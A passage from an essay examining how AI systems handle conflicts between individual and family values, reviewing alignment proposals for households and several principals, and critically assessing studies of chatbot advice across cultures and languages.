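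She also fears that "the common good" can become empty. If everyone claims to want only the common good, and the common good is whatever everyone claims to want, the phrase no longer refers to anything. Something similar can happen on a small scale in families. In 1974 the American management scholar Jerry Harvey described a hot afternoon on which he and his relatives drove more than fifty miles to Abilene, Texas, for a bad dinner. Each had agreed to go because the others seemed keen, but they later discovered that none of them had wanted to.

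Her third argument is that people often misreport what they want under social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. She sees signs of it in schooling that trains children to please people in authority, and in the gap between what children and adults say they value. A group may then have official values that hardly anyone in it holds. She also argues that collective values are more likely than individual ones to include hatreds that nobody can reconcile, because spite can be worthwhile between teams when it isn't between individuals. Suppose that each of 100 competitors can spend 1 unit of energy to destroy 10 units of a rival's. That lowers the average competitor's energy by only 0.1, so it isn't worth doing, but it can be if the same people form two hostile teams.

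The first argument is strong against internet rules but weak against families. A Sunday meal in a dying dialect is itself one of the ends that three generations share, rather than a means for them to pursue separate ends. Aliens who questioned each diner alone might still learn about it if they asked what the diners valued together, and to that extent she is right that individuals can tell them. She accepts that some important values are collective.

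Jessica Taylor's argument about falsification proves less than she hopes, because people may repeat their group's creed even when a pollster questions them alone. Treating every difference between children and adults as a sign of falsification is also risky, since people acquire most of their loyalties as they grow up. Michael Sandel and Alasdair MacIntyre would say that Frieda Yoder's faith was no less hers because her parents taught it to her. A better test is whether someone says the same thing in private, when nobody can punish the answer. Taylor's advice to start with the individual is sound on this practical point. The researchers who interviewed families and patients in China would have learned little about a patient's wishes from a son who spoke for his mother.

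### A household with five members

Geoffrey Miller, an American evolutionary psychologist, thinks that alignment researchers tend to imagine either one user, such as the passenger in a self-driving car, or the whole of humanity, and have skipped the cases in between. He asks them to consider a robot that serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. It cannot please all five and, like a butler or nanny, will have to work around the family's rivalries and resentments.

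Current methods would be of little help to such a robot. A reward model would score its answers by what strangers thought of similar ones. If the robot learned only from the people who gave it feedback, the toddler and the grandparent would hardly count. Yudkowsky considered people like them when he asked what a machine should do for someone whose own extrapolated wishes might not include being rescued, but his answer was to consult the wishes of humanity at large.

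Miller goes further and argues that no single agent can represent a group whose members' interests conflict, except in special cases such as agreeing on which side of the road to drive. This is too strong, because parents of quarrelling children act for all of them every day, if imperfectly, and the members of a household usually want many of the same things. Christian List and Philip Pettit's work also suggests that a group can form a view by binding itself to a procedure, and that somebody can then carry out that view. Miller does establish that conflict inside a household is a separate problem, which better knowledge of each member will not solve.

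Some of Miller's colleagues reply that aligning a machine with even one person is the harder part, and that researchers should do it first because a powerful machine that served nobody's interests could kill everyone. That is a reason to start with one person, but Miller worries about what happens afterwards, when people who think they have solved the problem for one user apply the solution to groups. Whoever gives the feedback would then control everybody else. In the household he describes, that is likely to be the parent who set up the robot.

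### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align an AI system with norms suited to its social role, negotiated by the people the system affects. These are roles for a machine, such as general-purpose assistant, not family roles such as daughter or father. People already judge doctors, teachers and nannies by the norms of their roles. Nobody expects a nanny to add up a household's preferences, but parents would dismiss one who let a toddler play with matches because the toddler wanted to.

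For Miller's robot, the norms might forbid it to read the parents the teenager's messages, require it to call for help if the grandparent falls, and leave the choice of dinner to whoever is cooking. These norms don't need a common scale of points. This approach also avoids counting the daughter's devotion against her, because an assistant whose role is to help her think would make sure she had considered her parents and then leave the decision to her, rather than calculate whether she should go.

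Her mother might object that this role takes a side. An assistant that leaves the decision to the daughter respects her autonomy, while one acting as a family counsellor might insist that they all talk first. The same difficulty arises if the grandparent has cancer and the family asks the robot not to mention it. Older Korean Americans and older European Americans in Los Angeles gave very different answers about what a doctor should do, so they would presumably write different norms for a robot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept this, since they expect different systems to serve different purposes. But the toddler cannot negotiate these norms, and in some households one person would dictate them to everyone else.

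### Several principals at once

Researchers have begun to give more attention to the people for whom a system acts. Economists call someone who delegates a task to another person a principal. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that one should ask "for whom" a system is aligned, and separates three sources of failure. The system's objective may be wrong, the people who rely on it may be unable to check what it does, or it may serve some of the people involved at the expense of others. One of these failures can occur without the others. An assistant that the daughter pays for could be aligned with her but misaligned with her parents. It might pursue exactly the goals she gave it and report to her honestly, while helping her talk her parents out of claims they were entitled to make.

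LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance, which engineers cannot settle by design alone. Institutions have to decide whose interests count, and the people affected need ways to contest the result. Families and communities have more standing in governance than in a reward model, because they can complain, bargain and organise. LaCroix does not offer, or claim to offer, a rule for whose interests should take priority.

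Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, likewise treat combining values as "a normative and social choice problem". They want systems in which several agents, human and artificial, reason about one another's values and negotiate. In their example, a city is deciding how to use its land, and planners, developers, residents and advocacy groups explain what they want, argue over a first plan and get a revised one. An advocacy group can take part as a body, with a position its members have agreed on, much as the Ogiek's land committees may one day speak for the forest. That is a larger role than any group has in Yudkowsky's scheme or in the choice between two answers.

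Negotiation favours people who can argue for their own interests. A developer can send a lawyer to every meeting, and a teenager can at least show that they object. A grandparent with Alzheimer's disease needs someone else to speak for them, and in most households that will be a relative who also has to pay for their care.

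## What AI systems advise when family and individual wishes conflict

People ask chatbots whether to obey their parents, leave a marriage or take a job abroad, and they usually ask alone. The answers are a more direct test of whether "human values" favour the individual than alignment researchers' papers are, because an adviser often has to lean one way. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten dilemmas to three AI systems and concluded that all three push people towards individualism, even in countries that put the family first. A close look at the study supports part of that conclusion but not the headline figures.

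### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

The systems were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. One dilemma is nearly the same as the eldest daughter's, except that the parents say they will be fine and the community tells the eldest to stay. In others, a husband expects his wife to give up her job, a family presses someone to accept a match with a person they feel nothing for, or a relative is seriously harming outsiders. Every message ends with "What should I do?"

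For the United States, Jeripity Venkata sent each message only in English, with no country named. For each of the other nine countries, each message had three versions: in the local language with no country named, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. This gave 30 answers for the United States and 90 for each other country, or 840 in all.

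Two further language models scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. The audit averages their scores and subtracts a figure for the user's country, taken from the World Values Survey of 2017–2022 and rescaled to the same range. A positive gap means the advice is more individualist than the survey figure. In the paper's worked example, advice to Indian women about keeping a career after marriage scores 3.9 and the survey figure is 2.08, so the gap is +1.82.

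The average gap was +0.76. GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) had similar gaps, and Gemini's was smaller (+0.46). By country, the gap was +1.85 for Nigeria, +0.82 for India and −0.43 for Japan. The dilemmas with the largest gaps were women's careers (+1.85) and arranged marriage (+1.78). On challenging a manager, the gap was −0.26, meaning the systems' advice was more deferential than predicted. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the systems learned from English-language advice that favours autonomy at home and caution at work, and that they reproduce an outdated stereotype of Japan.

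### What the survey questions asked

The paper's worked example mistakenly uses India's overall score, 2.08, instead of its score on women's careers, which the paper's list gives as 1.00. With that score, the gap would be +2.9. The mistake doesn't affect the country totals, which follow from the list, and it is a much smaller problem than the survey questions.

The paper identifies them by their codes, and the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), which catalogues survey data, publishes what each code stands for. IHSN's entries for Germany (*World Values Survey*, 2023) and the United States (*World Values Survey*, 2024) show that four of the five codes do not match the audit's descriptions.

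| Code | What the audit says it measures | What the survey asked about | Dilemmas that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Deference to authority | Confidence in the government | Leaving a degree the parents chose, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | A woman's career after marriage |
| Q45 | Attitudes to divorce | Greater respect for authority | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage |
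| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | The eldest child's job abroad, reporting a relative |

Jeripity Venkata may have used the right answers and printed the wrong question codes, but the scores are evidence against this. On "deference to authority", China has the most collectivist score possible and Mexico the most individualist, well ahead of the United States. That ranking would be strange for respect for parents and managers, but it is plausible for trust in government, which is how IHSN lists Q71. On "gender roles", Germany scores as more traditional than Russia. The audit therefore probably judged advice to the eldest child against national responses to a statement IHSN lists as "Men make better business executives than women do".

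Even with correct codes, the method would still have had problems. Someone can disapprove of divorce and also think that young people should find their own spouses, so attitudes to divorce are a poor guide to views on arranged marriage. A national average also cannot show what most Nigerians would tell this particular user, with these particular parents.

The rescaling adds another distortion. Japan's survey figure is 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas, and no advice can score above 5, so the gap on those four could only be zero or negative. Nigeria's figure is 1.00 on both marriage questions, so its gap there could only be zero or positive. The paper explains such values as national averages at the very end of the answer scale, but every respondent in the country would have had to give the same extreme answer to produce one.

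Japan's gap is negative because its survey figure averages 4.1, so the gap is not evidence of a stereotype. Averaged over all the versions, advice to Japanese users scored about 3.7, much the same as advice to Chinese and Mexican users. Advice to Indian users scored about 3.0, so the systems treated Indians, not the Japanese, as the most group-minded.

### What remains without the survey

Adding each reported gap back to the average survey figure recovers the score of the advice itself.

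| Dilemma | Average survey figure | Reported gap | Score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's career after marriage | 2.4 | +1.85 | 4.3 |
| Arranged marriage | 2.4 | +1.78 | 4.2 |
| Unhappy marriage | 2.4 | +1.44 | 3.9 |
| Religious event or career | 3.3 | −0.04 | 3.2 |
| Challenging a manager | 3.4 | −0.26 | 3.1 |

The average for all ten dilemmas is about 3.8. On this scoring, the systems leaned clearly towards the individual on questions about marriage and hardly at all on those about work. This contrast doesn't depend on what the survey asked.

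This finding depends on two AI judges whose scores correlated at only 0.575, so one judge's scores account for about a third of the variation in the other's. The judges saw the answer and the user's country but not the dilemma, and nobody checked their scores against those of human readers. Knowing the country could have led a judge to score the same sentence differently for an Indian user and an American one.

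The Nigerian data offer a small check on whether knowing the country swayed the judges. English was the local language for both Nigeria and the United States, so their versions with no country named were identical. The answers to those versions scored 4.17 for Nigeria and 4.23 for the United States, which suggests that knowing the country did not sway the judges much in this case. But the identical wording also means that a third of the supposed advice to Nigerians answered prompts that gave no sign the user was Nigerian.

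The wording of the dilemmas matters more. Jeripity Venkata meant them to be even-handed, but in most the user has already taken a side. One writes "I do not want to give up my career", and another hates the degree course and feels suffocated every day. An adviser who simply helps people do what they say they want would get a high score for individualism. To tell that adviser apart from one who favours the individual over the family, the audit needed some users who lean the other way, such as a woman who wants to leave work for her children while her friends call it a waste. The eldest child comes closest to neutral, since they don't mention wanting to leave.

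A high score is also not always a fault. One user has had severe anxiety for almost a year, and the family, out of shame, forbids the therapy a doctor has recommended. Few defenders of the family would want an adviser to side with the relatives in that case. In the dilemma about a relative who harms outsiders, it isn't clear which answer is individualist, because keeping quiet protects the family but harms the community. And an adviser who proposes that the daughter take the job and pay for a nurse would presumably score near the middle, as would an adviser who has no suggestion.

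### Does the language of the question matter?

Naming the country changed the advice somewhat. Across the nine countries, adding "I am from ..." to a message in the local language lowered the average score from 3.94 to 3.74. The score for advice to Mexicans fell from 4.05 to 3.52, while the score for advice to Brazilians rose slightly.

When the message named the country, the choice between English and the local language made little difference. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language, and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. After correction for the three comparisons, Claude's result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Gemini's clearly misses it.

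An earlier and better-known experiment found a stronger effect of language. Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang published "Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI" in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* reports that they gave OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese company Baidu's ERNIE the same questions in English and Chinese. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and chose between pairs of circles whose overlap represented a person's closeness to family or colleagues. Both models gave more group-minded answers in Chinese. When asked to choose an insurance slogan, GPT leaned towards one about "your family's future" in Chinese and "your future" in English. Telling a model in English to play a Chinese person had a similar effect to asking in Chinese.

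In *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) objected that two models and 4 to 12 questions per task were too few. They tested eight models with 30 to 60 questions per experiment and found almost no overall effect of language. A few models shifted on particular tasks, but none consistently. They also objected to using psychological scales designed for people, since a model has no group and its agreement with a statement about "my group" therefore means little.

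Sun and Wang's experiments do not refute the original result. Lu and colleagues had not released their questions, so Sun and Wang had to write new ones, and they used later versions of the models. In one experiment they told every model to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which could have removed a difference between the languages. *Nature Human Behaviour* declined to publish their criticism, saying it did not "fundamentally challenge or criticize" the original paper's conclusions to the extent the journal looked for. This editorial decision does not settle the scientific question.

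Later work is closer to Sun and Wang's view. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, ran eight tasks 100 times in each combination of model and language, with GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 as the main models. Changing the language shifted some measures in the same direction as differences between human cultures, and others in the opposite direction. Most of these tasks concerned perception and emotion, so they bear only indirectly on family duty. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared one model's moral judgements with national surveys and found that its answers varied by language without reproducing the differences between countries. A Korean daughter who writes in Korean therefore can't count on advice that reflects Korean opinion.

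### When a relative has done wrong

Researchers have also tested AI systems on dilemmas like that of the stolen sheep. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests six models on 1,296 short prompts in which somebody witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Each prompt includes one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or "Do you report it?"

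On average, the models answered yes more than nine times in ten when asked whether reporting the offender was right and whether they would do it. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when the offender was close to them. In one example, o3-mini answered that reporting a best friend for burglary was right because personal relationships should not outweigh the duty to act, but predicted that most people would stay loyal and keep quiet.

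The models' advice thus matches the view of the governor who praised the son for testifying, but they predict that many people would act as Confucius recommended. To show that the models undervalue loyalty, researchers would need to know what people think is right, because people may believe they should report crimes more often than they do. Four annotators judged whether witnesses should report the crime in 80 of the cases, and their answers were fairly close to the models' predictions of what people would do. This hints that the models' advice is stricter than people's own views, but four annotators are too few to establish it. The yes-or-no format also excluded the option many people prefer, which is to confront the relative in private.

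Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared models with people more directly. They took dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good and changed one detail at a time. In one dilemma, a gang holds hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. A changed version might replace the hostages with "your family", describe their terror vividly, or spell out the deaths that the killing would prevent.

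In a survey of 132 people on 20 dilemmas, putting a relative or friend at stake had the largest effect, making people 12 percentage points more willing to break a rule. Most of the 22 AI models responded more to the spelled-out benefits. When a relative or friend was at stake, the average shift ranged from 3 points for Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, to 7 points for DeepSeek's models. The largest models of known size shifted by 11 points, close to the human figure.

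So many models probably give close relationships less weight than people do. But the human estimate is rough, with a margin of 5 to 19 points, and the figures for the companies' models come from a larger set of dilemmas. The human response also isn't necessarily right, because it may harm an outsider, as it did the owner of the sheep.

### Individualist compared with whom?

Tests that use other comparisons give less uniform results. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten unlabelled answers, one written to suit each of ten world regions. Every model chose the Nordic answer most often, on average 20 per cent of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. They chose the Eastern European and Middle Eastern answers least. Yet when the models explained their choices, they cited loyalty to family and other close groups more often than any other value,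 in 38 per cent of explanations. An OpenAI model wrote all the answers, though human reviewers checked them, so the results show the models' preferences among one AI's portrayals of world cultures.

In 2026 *The Economist* asked 25 newer models the World Values Survey's questions. According to the investor Tunguz, most fell in the self-expression and individualism half of the survey's cultural map, but they were surprisingly far apart. A model's answers to a questionnaire may differ from the advice it gives a worried daughter.

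AI systems seem more cautious than some human advisers about telling people to leave a relationship. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) compared four inexpensive models with the most popular human replies to 11,565 posts on a Reddit relationship advice forum. One post came from a 19-year-old woman whose boyfriend insisted that they spend every weekend with his family, although he knew that large groups made her severely anxious. The top reply began "Girl run!!!" Three of the models classified her problem as an ordinary disagreement, and only one classified it as a violation of her boundaries.

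The models recommended leaving about half as often as the top commenters did on 153 posts where most commenters favoured leaving, typically because of abuse, infidelity or danger. Van Nuenen measured this by counting words and phrases, which can miss a reply's overall meaning. The forum also rewards blunt verdicts, so its top comments are an extreme standard. But a model that seems individualist compared with an Indian grandmother can still seem more hesitant than Reddit commenters to recommend leaving, and for a woman in danger that hesitancy may be a greater risk than individualism.

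### Whose values should the advice follow?

Developers can adjust how much weight a model gives to family ties. Sauter and Schirmer raised and lowered it in one small model by altering the model's internal activity. So even with a better survey, someone would still have to decide what good advice is.

Suppose two women's families have each found them a husband. Asha does not want to marry the man, but Nadia does, and she trusts her parents' judgement of him more than her own first impressions. Both women ask a chatbot what to do.

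One possible rule is that advice should match what most people in the user's country believe. The audit assumes this when it counts any distance from a national average as misalignment, although Jeripity Venkata concedes that the audit does not measure what users from a country want. Under this rule, an assistant would tell Asha to go ahead if she lives where most people favour arranged marriages, and would tell Nadia to reconsider if she lives in Berlin. It would treat each woman as wrong because of what her neighbours think. It is also unclear whose beliefs should count for Nadia, who may have grown up in Germany with parents from Punjab.

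A communitarian has no more reason than a liberal to accept this rule. If a daughter owes her parents obedience, she owes it whether 80 or 20 per cent of the country agrees. Local opinion is still information that an adviser must consider, because Asha needs to know whether her sisters will lose their own matches if she refuses.

A chatbot that follows the user's own values serves both women much better. Asha gets help refusing without losing her family, if possible. Nadia gets help deciding what to ask the man about money, children and where they would live. If she says that her parents' opinion should count for more than her feelings, the chatbot can accept that, just as a doctor can accept a patient's wish to let her son decide. Ruiping Fan would object that the chatbot has heard only one member of a family that should decide together. That is a good reason for it to be careful about judging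 the parents, but it does not show that they may decide for their daughter.

This rule has two weaknesses. Asha may write that she is happy to obey when she isn't, because her brother reads her messages. The user may also be her father, asking how to make her agree, and a chatbot that follows its user's values will work against her.

A minimum standard for everyone settles how a chatbot should respond to the father. Article 16 of the Universal Declaration and the African Union's protocol on women's rights require the free and full consent of both spouses, so this standard is not merely a Western preference. Under it, a chatbot may help the father explain why he likes the match, but may not help him threaten his daughter or hide her passport. The chatbot should tell Asha that she is entitled to refuse and, if she is in danger, where to find help. Nadia consents, so the standard gives no reason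 to discourage her.

The minimum has to stay small to do this. One that required the couple to be in love before the engagement would condemn Nadia's marriage along with forced ones. But a small minimum also leaves a lot undecided. The user in the audit's dilemma feels no connection with a decent, suitable person, and her family has already begun making plans. Nobody has threatened her, but if her mother cried or her father hinted that he would stop paying for her studies, she could find it very hard to say no.

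Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, suggest a way to find standards that different cultures could share. They trained models on survey answers from eight countries and had them negotiate in pairs, each keeping its main principles and giving way on lesser ones. The method draws on John Rawls's idea that people with different outlooks can support the same principles for their own reasons. In a comparison between the United States and Thailand, ordinary debate between the models drifted towards the American position, while the negotiated results stayed closer to the middle. But each model represents a whole country, so Asha's refusal would count only as a small part of her country's average, even though the minimum exists to protect people in her position.

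The most defensible combination is to apply the minimum to everyone, follow the user's own values above it, and treat local opinion as a fact about her situation. To do that, a chatbot has to find out what she values, but the audit allowed it only one reply. *CultureConverse* (2026) instead tests assistants over several turns, on matters that include duties to parents and a family's opinion of a partner in East and South-East Asia. In a longer conversation, the chatbot could ask what would happen if she said no. Her answer would reveal far more than "I am from India" about whether she is in Asha's position or Nadia's.
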